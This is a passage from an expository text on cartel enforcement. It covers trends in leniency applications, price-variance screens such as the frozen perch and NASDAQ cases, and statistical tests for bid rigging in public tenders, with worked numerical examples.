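More surprisingly, opening an investigation did not make firms in that market apply for leniency at a faster rate, whereas a raid in the confession game made firms much more willing to confess. One likely reason is that many raids follow a confession, so full immunity is already taken and the remaining firms can compete only for discounts.

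Investigations did have an effect in other markets. Among cartels with overlapping members, 78 of 176 applications came within half a year of a raid in a related cartel. A firm whose partner in one market is under investigation may worry about what that partner will reveal about their cartel in another. The pattern also fits Hammond's 2001 report that more than half of the Division's grand jury investigations of international cartels had begun with leads from a separate market.

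Zhou's data also support the case for certainty. Before the 2002 reform, only 24% of the cartels the Commission detected had a member that applied for leniency before the investigation began. The share nearly tripled afterwards. This is stronger evidence that the reform helped the Commission discover cartels than a rise in total applications would be.

Gärtner and Zhou (2012) found that firms often apply for leniency long after their cartel has collapsed. This is consistent with the confession game, in which a firm with no future cartel profits to lose finds it easiest to confess. Such a late confession doesn't spare customers the cartel's high prices, but it lets the authority punish the members and lets customers claim damages, both of which may deter future cartels.

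### The fall in applications

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, and Lapenta reports a 65% fall across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. Of the jurisdictions that received applications and reported figures for the whole period, 82% had fewer applications in 2021 than in 2015.

The OECD has since published yearly growth rates up to 2024 for a group of jurisdictions that leaves out the United States. Setting 2015 at 100, they give roughly these levels:

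| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 75 | 78 | 67 | 36 | 41 | 50 | 79 | 63 |

The pandemic explains much of the collapse in leniency applications in 2020, when cartel raids also fell by 64%, but applications had already been falling for years. They recovered until 2023, then dropped by 20% in 2024. A few countries receive most of the applications, so one busy or quiet authority can change the total a lot.

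American cartel fines fell even further. Buckland, Fresquez and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global Cartel Forecast*, put them at $6 million in 2025, as much as Tokai Carbon alone had paid in the graphite electrode case and nearly $3 billion less than a decade earlier. The figure is a law firm's count, and the drop is so large partly because the earlier period included record fines on banks for manipulating currency markets. Fines also come years after an investigation begins, so the 2025 total partly reflects how few firms applied for leniency around 2020. But Buckland and colleagues also point to a shift towards smaller domestic cases and the departure of more than 4,000 people from the Justice Department as a whole, and they expected 2026 to be subdued too.

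Many lawyers say customers' lawsuits discourage cartel members from confessing, particularly since a 2014 EU directive made such suits easier to bring. A member that confesses rarely appeals against the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it before it becomes final against the others. Customers can then sue the confessor first, which raises the damages it expects to pay.

Bodnar and colleagues (2021) tested whether damages claims discourage confessions in an experiment with three sellers. When victims could claim damages, fewer sellers applied for leniency and cartels became more stable, though the drop in applications was not statistically significant. Lapenta studied nine EU countries that had recently introduced damages rules and found that applications fell afterwards in most of them. In some, however, the decline had started earlier, and in others applications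 later rose. The EU directive behind these rules also limited the damages that a confessor could owe. Applications fell at about the same time in the United States, which had not recently changed its rules on damages. Lawsuits may have discouraged confessions in Europe, but they cannot explain the whole decline.

A confessor has to pay lawyers, search old files and often apply in several countries. In a 2014 survey by the French authority, 22% of lawyers and 10% of businesses complained about the burden. In another survey, from 2019 and 2020, 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators called cost the main reason for the decline. Even a modest cost could keep a firm from confessing. In the confession game, a firm that owed single damages and expected no more cartel profits saved only 4 by confessing, so an extra cost of 5 would keep it silent. Costs may have risen as investigations grew longer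 and involved more authorities. However, these surveys measure opinions, and most respondents did not name cost as the main cause.

The hopeful explanation is that leniency has deterred so many cartels that few remain to confess. The OECD found about a third fewer cartel investigations in 2022–2024 than at the start of the decade, and cartel decisions were about 20% below their earlier peak. These declines could mean that there are fewer cartels, or that authorities are catching fewer of them.

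Discovered cartels last about eight years on average, so the number of cartels should change slowly. Leniency applications, however, nearly halved in 2020 and more than doubled over the next three years. Changes that fast must mostly reflect changes in firms' willingness to confess. Deterrence could still account for part of the slower decline in applications before 2020, and nobody has the data to rule that out.

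Firms have less reason to confess if they think the authority will not find the cartel without them. Ysewyn and Kahmann (2018) found that nearly all the cartel cases the European Commission decided between 2006 and 2017 began with an immunity applicant. Members of a stable cartel who noticed this could conclude that they were safe if they all stayed silent. The Commission opened only six cartel investigations between 2020 and 2024, according to the law firm Linklaters. In the confession game, even a small fall in the chance of conviction could make silence the better choice.

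Detection may have weakened partly because confessions crowded out other cases, and authorities have also had more mergers to handle. Lapenta found that programmes received the most applications when they were 12 to 24 years old and fewer after that. However, his data cover only seven years, so he could not separate the effect of a programme's age from whatever was reducing applications everywhere at the time.

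The link between raids and applications is hard to interpret, because a confession often leads to a raid. The two also moved in opposite directions during the recovery, when applications rose by 23% in 2022 and 58% in 2023 while raids fell in both years. The Commission clarified its leniency terms in late 2022, and other authorities revised theirs from 2024, so some firms may have responded to better terms or to the end of the pandemic.

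Weaker enforcement still explains more of the decline than the other causes, because it could affect countries with very different rules on damages and criminal penalties. The American authorities argued something similar in the OECD discussion *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), describing their efforts to increase the risk of detection so that cartel members would defect. If they are right, an authority that wants more confessions should first show that it can find cartels without them.

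## Screening prices for unusual uniformity

*Detecting Cartels* notes that cartels come to light either because someone observes the members communicating or because someone notices what their agreement does to prices and sales. Confessions, tips and secret recordings reveal the communication. Without a confession, an authority can still look for the effect on the market by using a screen, which is a statistic or test applied to market data to pick out markets or firms that deserve investigation.

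Few authorities screened systematically in 2013, according to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), but 15 of the 27 in a 2016 survey did some screening. Most say little about their methods and results because they fear that cartels will adapt. The public evidence therefore comes largely from economists, who often study cartels that prosecutors have already exposed.

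Some screens only identify markets where a cartel would be easy to run, such as those with few sellers, identical products and steady demand. Others look for signs that a cartel is operating. A high price can be a sign, but a price of £72 for road salt looks suspicious only to someone who knows that competing firms would charge £60, and investigators rarely have the cost data to work that out. Economists have therefore looked for a sign that does not require knowing the competitive price, and one candidate is a price that changes too little.

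### Why a cartel's price may be steadier

When Alder's costs rise under competition, it changes its price without asking anyone. In a cartel it has to consult Birch, and every call or meeting creates evidence. Each firm sells 50,000 tonnes a year, so raising the price by £1 a tonne earns it £50,000 a year, which may not be worth the risk of another meeting. If Alder's costs fall instead and it lowers its price alone, Birch will probably think Alder is cheating.

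*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) cites two theoretical models that explain why a cartel's prices might be unusually stable. In Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico's model, the members cannot see one another's costs. If the cartel let the firm with the lowest costs charge less and sell more, every firm would claim to have low costs. Keeping the price fixed removes that incentive. In Harrington and Chen's model, the cartel passes on only part of each change in costs to avoid making customers suspicious.

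### The coefficient of variation

The usual measure of steadiness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of prices divided by their mean:

CV = s / m

Dividing by the mean allows comparison between a £3 product and a £300 one. Suppose the cost of supplying road salt changes over six winters. Competing firms charge their cost plus £20, while a cartel starts from a price of £72 and passes on only a third of each change in cost.

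| £ per tonne | Winter 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 40 | 37 | 46 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 40 | 3 | 0.075 |
| Price under competition | 60 | 57 | 66 | 60 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 0.050 |
| Price under the cartel | 72 | 71 | 74 | 72 | 71 | 72 | 72 | 1 | 0.014 |

The competitive prices differ from their mean of 60 by 0, −3, 6, 0, −3 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 54 and average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. Dividing 3 by the mean of 60 gives 0.050. The same steps give 0.014 for the cartel, less than a third as much. Most of the gap comes from the cartel's smaller price changes, and the rest comes from its higher mean.

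### The identical-bid programme

The oldest large screen of public data looked for a cruder kind of uniformity, identical bids. On 24 April 1961 President Kennedy signed Executive Order 10936 (reproduced by The American Presidency Project), which covered publicly bid federal contracts above $10,000. An agency that received two or more identical bids for such a contract had to report them to the Attorney General within 20 days of awarding it. The report had to list every bidder with its unit price, discounts and treatment of freight costs, and explain how the agency had chosen between the equal bids. The same rule applied to sales of government property, and the Attorney General was to invite state and local governments to send in similar reports.

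Kennedy hoped the reports would help prosecutors and discourage firms from submitting identical bids. In the order, he acknowledged that the paperwork might get in the way of enforcement and told the Attorney General to prevent this.

The programme produced long reports. The Justice Department's *Identical bidding in public procurement* (1962) ran to 434 pages, and the department's report for 1974 still had 111. In the 1970s the department set up a unit to investigate tenders with identical bids, and in six years it did not uncover a single conspiracy. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues attribute this account to Frederick Warren-Boulton, a former senior official in the Antitrust Division. It is one insider's recollection, but it is consistent with Reagan's *Executive Order 12430* (1983), which abolished the reports because they were "ineffective" and used resources that could do more against antitrust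 violations elsewhere.

A sensible cartel has little reason to submit identical bids. If Alder and Birch both bid £72, the town has to choose between them, perhaps by drawing lots, and the cartel no longer controls who wins. A cover bid from Birch avoids this. Comanor and Schankerman (1976), in *Identical Bids and Cartel Behavior*, concluded that a small group of colluding firms would be unlikely to keep up identical bids except in extreme circumstances. They thought the government had been wrong to treat such bids as a sign of collusion in highly concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales. Honest firms can also submit identical bids, for example when they all quote a manufacturer's list price. The programme was therefore likely to collect innocent matches and miss well-run cartels, whose members could read in the published order what to avoid.

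### Frozen perch

The variance screen looks for prices with an unusually low coefficient of variation. It came from a study of a cartel that had already collapsed. Several suppliers had rigged bids for frozen seafood sold to the Defense Personnel Support Center in Philadelphia, which bought food for the US military. Some were convicted, and government economists collected price data for the sentencing. In a 2006 journal article, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues used the data on frozen perch because they could also get the price of fresh perch, the main cost.

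Their data run from January 1987 to September 1989. News of an investigation broke up the cartel in the summer of 1988. The researchers left out about ten weeks as a transition and compared average weekly prices before and after it.

| $ per pound | During the cartel | After the collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 3.544 | 2.970 | −16.2% |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 | +263% |
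| CV of price | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |
| Mean cost | 0.722 | 0.771 | +6.8% |
| Standard deviation of cost | 0.114 | 0.173 | +51.8% |

The price fell even though fresh perch became more expensive, and it began to follow that cost more closely. Its variability changed much more than its level. An investigator who did not know the competitive price could overlook a 16% drop, but a fourfold rise in the coefficient of variation is hard to miss.

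Some of that rise came from costs, which also varied more after the collapse. In an earlier presentation of their work, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor allowed for this by dividing the standard deviation of price by that of cost. The ratio was 0.68 during the cartel and 1.66 afterwards, an increase of about 145%. This is still large, but little more than half the unadjusted rise. Both figures come from one product, one buyer and one cartel.

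### Petrol stations in Louisville

The researchers then tried the screen on petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, where nobody had reported a cartel. They thought a cartel covering the whole city would be too difficult to organise and police, so they looked for smaller ones. The Justice Department had prosecuted petrol cartels with as few as two stations and as many as fifty. A local cartel should appear as a cluster of neighbouring stations with higher and steadier prices than the rest of the city.

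The price data came from fleet cards, which companies give to employees who drive for work. Each purchase showed the price at one station on one day. The data covered 279 stations, about two-thirds or more of the city's total, from February 1996 to August 2002. Every station had some days without a fleet-card purchase, and the researchers filled these gaps with statistical estimates.

The researchers found no suspicious cluster. The highest coefficient of variation at any station was about one and a half times the lowest, compared with a fourfold difference in the perch case. The most expensive stations were mostly on major roads with no close competitor. Stations along Dixie Road had slightly higher and steadier prices than most, but the differences were small, and the researchers suggested that oil companies might be setting the prices at some stations centrally. The earlier presentation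 reported that a similar search of Cincinnati, using data on 140 of about 400 stations, also found nothing suspicious.

As the researchers acknowledged, this could mean that Louisville's stations were competing or that the screen had missed a cartel. The screen compared stations with one another, so it could not have found a cartel that included nearly all of them. It also calculated one figure for each station over six and a half years, which a cartel lasting a few months would hardly have changed. There was no known petrol cartel to test the screen on, so nobody could say how large a cluster's deviation had to be to count as suspicious.

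### The missing eighths on NASDAQ

The best-known success of a uniformity screen is a 1994 study of NASDAQ by the financial economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, which did not use the coefficient of variation. NASDAQ is the American stock market in which competing dealers quote prices for each share. A dealer buys at one price, the bid, and sells at a higher one, the ask, keeping the difference, called the spread. At the time, dealers quoted most shares in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

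Christie and Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded NASDAQ shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote ends in an even eighth, the spread can never be narrower than 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at those prices paid the dealers at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Shares of similar companies on the New York and American stock exchanges were quoted in all eight fractions, so avoiding odd eighths was not a general habit of share trading. Christie and Schultz tested other explanations, such as differences in trading volume, but could not account for the pattern, and they asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

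A variance screen on the share prices would have found nothing, because the prices moved freely from day to day. The dealers instead kept the charge for trading uniform, and an investigator had to know how dealers earn money to think of checking it.

Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to quote odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. Christie and Schultz documented the change with another economist, Jeffrey Harris, and found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft had switched together. Dealers' costs cannot have halved overnight, so the old spreads were wider than they needed to be.

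That did not prove an agreement. Some economists argued that brokers sent their customers' orders to favoured dealers whatever those dealers quoted, so a dealer gained little business by narrowing its spread. Each dealer could then have kept to even eighths for its own reasons. The Justice Department obtained recordings of calls in which traders pressured traders at other firms who had broken the convention. In July 1996 it brought a civil case against 24 firms and settled it the same day. The firms paid no fine and admitted nothing, but agreed to record a sample of their traders' calls and let the department listen. Investors who had sued the dealers later settled for about $1 billion.

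Prosecutors used the statistics to decide where to look, then learned from recorded telephone calls how the dealers enforced the convention. Few traders in other markets record their calls, so investigators there cannot count on such quick confirmation.

### What the early Libor studies saw

The London interbank offered rate, or Libor, was a benchmark interest rate that determined payments on loans and financial contracts around the world. For the US dollar rate, 16 banks each estimated every morning what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. The banks did not have to show that they had borrowed at the rates they submitted.

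In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' Libor submissions with the cost of insuring each bank's debt against default. Several banks that insurers considered risky were reporting low borrowing costs. The newspaper suggested these banks were trying not to look desperate for cash, but said its analysis did not prove manipulation.

Rosa Abrantes-Metz, who had worked on the perch study, then examined the submissions with Kraten, Metz and Seow in a paper whose final version appeared in 2012. They found some odd patterns, including quotes that hardly differed from bank to bank before August 2007, although the banks were not equally creditworthy. But the level of Libor stayed close to other short-term interest rates, and they concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate.

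In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million over its submissions to benchmark interest rates. The bank's messages showed traders asking the staff who submitted the rates to raise or lower them to suit the traders' positions. During the financial crisis, managers had also told those staff to submit low rates to protect the bank's reputation.

A comparison of levels could hardly reveal manipulation on this scale. If one bank raises its submission by four basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and remains among the middle eight, Libor rises by 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 basis points. On contracts worth $10 billion, that is worth $125,000 over three months, enough to tempt a trader. But a change of half a basis point is far too small to stand out from the ordinary movement of interest rates. The similarity of the quotes was a better clue, but it could have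 been innocent, since a bank that had not borrowed that morning could have copied the previous day's figure or followed its peers. Banks could also have deliberately understated their borrowing costs without forming a cartel, because each had its own reason to look healthy.

In December 2013 the European Commission fined a group of banks €1.7 billion for cartels in contracts tied to euro and yen benchmark rates. Confessions had established that the banks were colluding. Barclays and UBS paid no fines for the cartels they had revealed.

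### When steady prices mislead

*The Impact of Collusion on Price Behavior* compares Archer Daniels Midland's lysine and citric acid cartels, which ran on almost the same rules. Lysine prices varied less during the conspiracy than outside it, as the theory predicts, while citric acid prices varied more. Because two cartels with the same organiser can produce opposite results, a steady price is not a reliable sign of collusion, even among proven cartels.

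A cartel's price may vary more than a competitive one because the members have to raise it first. Suppose that Alder and Birch move from £60 to £72 in steps, to avoid alarming the towns, and charge 60, 63, 66, 69, 72 and 72 over six winters. The mean is 67 and the standard deviation about 4.5, so the coefficient of variation is 0.067, higher than under competition. Cheating has a similar effect, because the price falls when the cartel breaks down and rises when it recovers. The screen works best on a cartel whose members have reached their chosen price and keep to it.

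Markets without a cartel can also have steady prices. If the cost of salt stayed at £40 for six winters, competing firms would charge £60 every year and the coefficient of variation would be zero. Long contracts and published price lists can keep prices steady while costs change. Tacit collusion can also keep prices steady. Rivals' prices can rise and fall together because they share costs such as diesel.

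An investigator with cost data can rule out some of these causes by comparing the variation in price with the variation in cost, as in the perch study. In the salt example, the ratio of price variation to cost variation is 3 ÷ 3 = 1 under competition and 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 under the cartel. A market with flat costs would no longer look suspicious just because its price was flat. However, this comparison requires cost data, and the variance screen was attractive because it didn't.

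A suspicious price can also have an ordinary cause. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues reported that the Federal Trade Commission already monitored petrol for unusually high prices, and that the anomalies tended to be brief or to follow an obvious event such as a broken pipeline. An authority has to check each such anomaly before dismissing it.

Setting the threshold is harder still. A threshold of about 0.06, midway between the two perch figures, would flag the salt cartel (0.014) but also the competitive salt market (0.050). The right threshold depends on how much prices in that industry normally vary, and to learn that, an economist needs a period of known collusion and one of known competition in the same industry.

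A screen can miss a cartel if it covers the wrong dates. Suppose the salt firms compete for the six winters in the table and then collude for six winters at the cartel prices. An economist who does not know when the cartel began and treats all twelve winters as one series gets a mean of 66, a standard deviation of 6.4 and a coefficient of variation of 0.097. That coefficient is almost twice the one for competition, because the jump in the average price from £60 to £72 adds more variation than the steadier cartel prices remove.

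Abrantes-Metz and colleagues acknowledged that ideally they would have calibrated their petrol screen on the collapse of a petrol cartel. They listed advantages of the method, including that a cartel that knew about the screen would still have the burden of coordinating more price changes to escape it, but they were unsure whether searching for cartels this way was a good use of an authority's limited resources. Public tenders give an investigator more data, because the buyer records who lost and by how much, as well as the price it paid.

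## Testing bids for signs of rigging

A public body that opens sealed bids usually records them all. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) uses Swiss records of this kind, which list each firm's name, address and price. Some buyers also keep an engineer's estimate of what the job should cost, or a reserve price, which is the most they will pay.

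Tender records suit screening better than ordinary sales data. All the firms price the same job at the same time, so a rise in the cost of diesel cannot explain why their bids differ. The same firms often bid in dozens of the same tenders, and the buyer can hand over the records without alerting the firms.

COMCO, the Swiss competition commission, gave Wallimann and colleagues data on two cartels after disguising the bids by multiplying them by a factor between 1 and 1.2. This did not affect most of the researchers' measures, because they are ratios.

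### A tender worked by hand

Suppose four firms bid 100, 108, 109 and 110 (in thousands of pounds) to resurface a road. The mean is 106.75, and the squared differences from it add up to 62.75. With so few bids, the variance is this sum divided by one less than the number of bids, or 62.75 ÷ 3 = 20.9, and the standard deviation is 4.57. The coefficient of variation is 4.57 ÷ 106.75, or 4.3%.

Another common measure, the relative distance, compares the winner's lead with the spread of the losing bids:

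RD = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

The winner's lead is 8 and the losing bids of 108, 109 and 110 have a standard deviation of 1, so the relative distance is 8. The table compares this tender with one with bids of 100, 103, 109 and 118.

| Bids | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Winner's lead | Standard deviation of losing bids | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
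| 100, 108, 109, 110 | 106.75 | 4.57 | 4.3% | 8 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 100, 103, 109, 118 | 107.50 | 7.94 | 7.4% | 3 | 7.55 | 0.4 |

Cover bids tend to produce the first pattern. Honest bidders start from what the job would cost them, which varies with their distance from the site, their workload and their guesses about ground conditions, so their bids spread out. A firm submitting a cover bid only needs a price safely above the winner's and low enough to look serious. Under the instruction in the British demolition case to go 8% to 10% above a bid, three rivals covering a bid of 100 could have submitted 108, 109 and 110. Members of a cartel in the Swiss region of See-Gaster generally kept their cover bids at least 2% to 3% above the chosen winner's.

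Wallimann and colleagues had data on three Swiss road-building cartels. In Ticino, every road builder took part and the cartel rigged all public tenders from January 1999 to March 2005, so the researchers could compare those tenders with later ones. They combined the data from the other two cartels, in See-Gaster and Graubünden. Their normalised gap divides the winner's lead by the average gap between neighbouring bids, so a value of 1 means the lead is typical. The normalised gap is 2.4 for the first tender above and 0.5 for the second.

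| Average over tenders | Every bidder in the cartel | Competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ticino, CV | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Ticino, normalised gap | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| See-Gaster and Graubünden, CV | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| See-Gaster and Graubünden, normalised gap | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Rigged bids were much closer together in all three cartels, but the winner's lead was a strong signal only in Ticino.

### Why one tender proves nothing

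Honest firms could easily have submitted the first set of bids. The three losers may have bought asphalt from the same plant at the same price, while the winner had its own plant or a crew already working nearby.

An earlier Swiss rule flagged a tender if its coefficient of variation was below 6% and its relative distance was above 1. When Wallimann and colleagues applied this rule to the Ticino data, it wrongly flagged about 15% of the competitive tenders, though there were only 33 of these. On data from the other two cartels, the rule did little better than chance, mainly because it missed rigged tenders. A threshold that works for one cartel may therefore fail for another, even in the same country and industry.

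The rule can also miss rigged tenders. If an honest outsider joins the first tender with a bid of 125, the coefficient of variation rises to 8.2% and the relative distance falls to just under 1, so the rule no longer flags the tender, although the four cartel bids have not changed. When Wallimann and colleagues added three simulated honest bids to each rigged Ticino tender, the rule flagged only 15% of the tenders. This is one reason researchers now combine many measures using machine learning. Wallimann and colleagues also left out tenders with fewer than four bids. With only two bidders, such as the salt suppliers Alder and Birch, the relative distance cannot be calculated, because a single losing bid has no spread.

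The first pattern is more suspicious when the same group of firms keeps producing it. If 15% of honest tenders meet the rule, an honest group that bids together 20 times should be flagged about three times, so fifteen flags would need explaining. The explanation could still be innocent. For example, three firms that always buy from the same asphalt plant will bid close together every time. To rule this out, an economist has to examine the firms' costs.

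### Do losing bids follow costs?

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, examined bids for state highway work on Long Island, New York. Most jobs drew bids from several members of the suspected ring, one serious and the others deliberately higher. Porter and Zona therefore checked whether the losing bids depended on costs in the way that honest bids should.

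Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, explain the method. Porter and Zona estimated one model of which firm bids lowest and another of how all the bidders rank. If every bid is honest, the same costs should matter to the same degree in both. A standard model for the lowest bid is

P(firm i is lowest) = exp(βzᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ)

where zᵢ is a measure of the firm's cost, such as its distance from the site, and β shows how strongly that measure affects its chances. Suppose β is −0.05 per mile. A firm 10 miles away will then underbid one 30 miles away 73% of the time. If both lose to a third firm, the nearer one should still be the lower of the two 73% of the time. But if both are submitting cover bids, they have no reason to consult their costs, and the nearer firm may be lower only about half the time. The β estimated from the losing bids would then be close to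 zero.

Porter and Zona found that the bids and rankings of firms outside the ring were related to costs, while the ranking of the ring's higher bids was not. If this were only because Porter and Zona had measured costs badly, the outsiders' rankings should have looked random too.

An innocent explanation is still possible. A firm with a full order book may submit a careless high bid just to stay on the buyer's list, and its losing bids would then not follow its costs. But if this were common, some outsiders should have done it too. The greater limitation is that Porter and Zona needed to know which firms to suspect and needed honest firms to compare them with, and an investigator who starts with only a set of tenders has neither.

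### Are bids independent once costs are known?

Bajari and Ye designed tests for that investigator. They studied contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998 for seal coating, which means spreading oil and crushed stone on a road to make it last longer. They tested the 450 bids on the 138 contracts that had a usable engineer's estimate. For each bid, they divided the price by the estimate and used regression to predict this ratio from the firm's distance from the site, the nearest rival's distance, how much of the firm's capacity was in use, its rivals' spare capacity and its experience in the state.

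A bid's residual is the part that the regression doesn't predict. Honest firms don't share their cost estimates, so one firm's residual should not help predict another's. If firms rig their bids, the residuals may be correlated. Bajari and Ye tested for this correlation in 23 pairs of firms that had bid against each other at least four times. Four pairs failed the test at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one failure. Three of those four pairs had bid against each other only 7 to 15 times and, according to people in the industry, worked in different parts of the market.

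The fourth pair, which Bajari and Ye call firms 2 and 4, had met 67 times, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.52. To judge whether this could be chance, they converted the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3)

where n is the number of meetings. This gives −0.583 × 8 = −4.7, and chance alone would rarely produce a value beyond ±2. When firm 2 bid high for its costs, firm 4 tended to bid low, as they would if they were taking turns to submit cover bids.

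Their other test checks whether two firms would swap bids if they swapped locations and workloads. Honest firms should, because only costs should determine how a firm bids. A cartel member, however, may bid less aggressively against its partner than against an outsider with the same costs. Firms 2 and 5 failed the test, with a result that chance would produce in about 0.4% of honest pairs. But among 23 honest pairs, at least one result that extreme would turn up about 9% of the time. The stronger reason for suspicion is that the owners of both firms had already been punished for rigging seal-coat bids together.

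An unmeasured cost could make competing firms fail either test. If two firms always use a quote from the same subcontractor, their residuals will rise and fall together even without an agreement. Bajari and Ye at first left out firms' experience in the state, and many pairs failed. They described the pattern to contractors, who immediately pointed out that a firm needs to know each state's regulations. Two pairs still failed after they included experience, and the contractors could not suggest any missing cost that would explain them.

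Bajari and Ye then calculated the profit margins the bids implied if each pair was colluding. The margins were much higher than two experienced owners of seal-coating firms thought plausible. Bajari and Ye therefore judged competition far more likely, though the two pairs stayed on the list of possible cartels. The industry had a record of collusion, so the check depends on the owners' honesty as well as their knowledge.

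Passing the tests doesn't clear a firm either. If every firm in the market multiplied its honest bid by 1.1, the bids would pass both tests, and the coefficient of variation and relative distance would not change. Bajari and Ye knew of no cartel that had been this careful. Even so, Wallimann and colleagues report that the tests missed too many colluding pairs when Imhof tried them on the Ticino cartel in 2017.

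### Missing bids around the winning price

Investigators can seldom get the cost data that these tests need. Oderbolz, Rutz and colleagues (2026), drawing on their work as consultants to a Swiss canton, write in *Detecting Bid Rigging* that such data are usually business secrets. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) developed a way to test for competition without cost data.

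For each bid, they calculated

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

The winner has a negative Δ and the losers have positive ones. If the reserve price in the first worked tender were 120, the winner's Δ would be −8 ÷ 120, or −6.7%, and the closest loser's would be +6.7%. Chassang and colleagues calculated Δ for bids in about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese cities between 2004 and 2018, and about 78,000 held by the national ministry of construction and transport between 2001 and 2006. In both groups, surprisingly few firms won or lost by a very small margin.

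This is suspicious because a winner with no close rival could have charged more. Let c be a firm's cost, b its bid and D(b) its chance of winning at that bid. An honest firm chooses b to make its expected profit, (b − c) × D(b), as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b × D′(b) / D(b) = −b / (b − c)

The left side is the elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in the firm's chance of winning when it raises its bid by 1%. Costs cannot be negative, so the right side is always −1 or lower. If an honest firm has won 300 contracts, raising all its bids by 1% should therefore have lost it at least about three of them. If no rival was within 1% of it in any of the 300, it could have charged 1% more on every contract without losing any, whatever its costs were. In parts of the Japanese data, the elasticity was close to zero.

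The test is lenient because it allows for any cost, however low. An investigator who knew that the firm's costs were 90% of its bids could apply a much stricter test. Raising the bids by 1% would increase the firm's margin from 10% to 11% of the original bids, so an honest firm should have stood to lose at least 27 of the 300 contracts by doing so.

Chassang and colleagues made the test stricter by also considering lower bids. In the city auctions, half of the losing bids were above the winning bid by no more than 2% of the reserve price. A firm that cut its bids by 2% would have more than quadrupled its wins, which would have raised its profit if its margin was above about 2.6%. If its margin was smaller, raising its bids by 1% would have increased its profit on each contract by more than a third, and its total profit unless it lost over a quarter of its wins. A firm therefore cannot claim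 both that its costs were too high for it to cut its bids and that they were too low for it to raise them.

They also checked some innocent explanations. Rounding bids to convenient numbers might leave gaps, but the gap was much smaller among bids below 80% of the reserve price than among those above 90%. When they removed each winning bid and compared the rest, close bids were not missing. A firm might accept a low price if it expected to renegotiate later, but the contracts tied payment for extra work to the original bid, so a higher bid would still have been more profitable.

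Japan's competition authority had investigated four groups of firms in the national data. For makers of traffic signs, bridges and floodgates, the gap disappeared after the investigations began. It remained for suppliers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. This is good evidence that the gap is linked to collusion, though four groups are a small sample.

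The argument assumes that winning one contract does not change a firm's costs on later ones. A firm that badly wants a job for the experience might bid low enough to fail the test without colluding.

### Who wins when bids are almost equal

Cartel members often take turns winning contracts, or let the firm that held a contract last year keep it. Neither pattern is strong evidence of collusion, because competition can produce both. A firm that has just won a large job is busy, so its costs on the next one are higher and a rival may well underbid it. A dairy that already delivers to a town's schools has its lorries there and can often supply them more cheaply than a newcomer.

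Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*, rule out cost differences as an explanation by looking only at tenders where the lowest two bids were very close. If an idle firm and a busy one bid against each other many times, the idle firm should win most of the contracts because its costs are lower. But when their bids are within a fraction of a percent of each other, both firms have already taken their costs into account, so which bid is slightly lower should be close to a coin toss. If the idle firm wins 90 out of 100 such contests, its lower costs cannot be the reason, and the firms may have agreed whose turn it was. The same comparison works for firms that keep winning the same contract. A 2022 version of the paper applied it to Japanese municipal auctions and Ohio milk auctions.

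Collusion does not always squeeze bids together. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, found that it had little effect on the distribution of bids in the American milk market, although it changed the distribution in the 12 other markets they studied. Comparing narrow winners and losers could still expose a cartel in the milk market, because that test depends on who wins. But the test needs close contests, and a cartel that always keeps its cover bids 8% above the winner's will not provide any.

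*Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) also relies on close bids. It covers about 42,000 construction auctions held by the Japanese national government, worth about $40 billion. The government keeps the reserve price secret, and if every bid is above it, the firms bid again. Before rebidding, they learn the lowest bid but not the reserve price.

Suppose the two lowest bids in the first round are 100 and 100.5, and the reserve price is 97. The two firms seem to have nearly the same costs, so each should have about the same chance of being lowest in the second round. The runner-up may even have a better chance, because it now knows the bid it has to beat. If the lowest bidder from the first round is lowest again in 20 out of 20 such contests, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in a million. A cartel would easily explain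 it, because the members have chosen the winner but cannot know how low it will have to bid to meet the reserve price.

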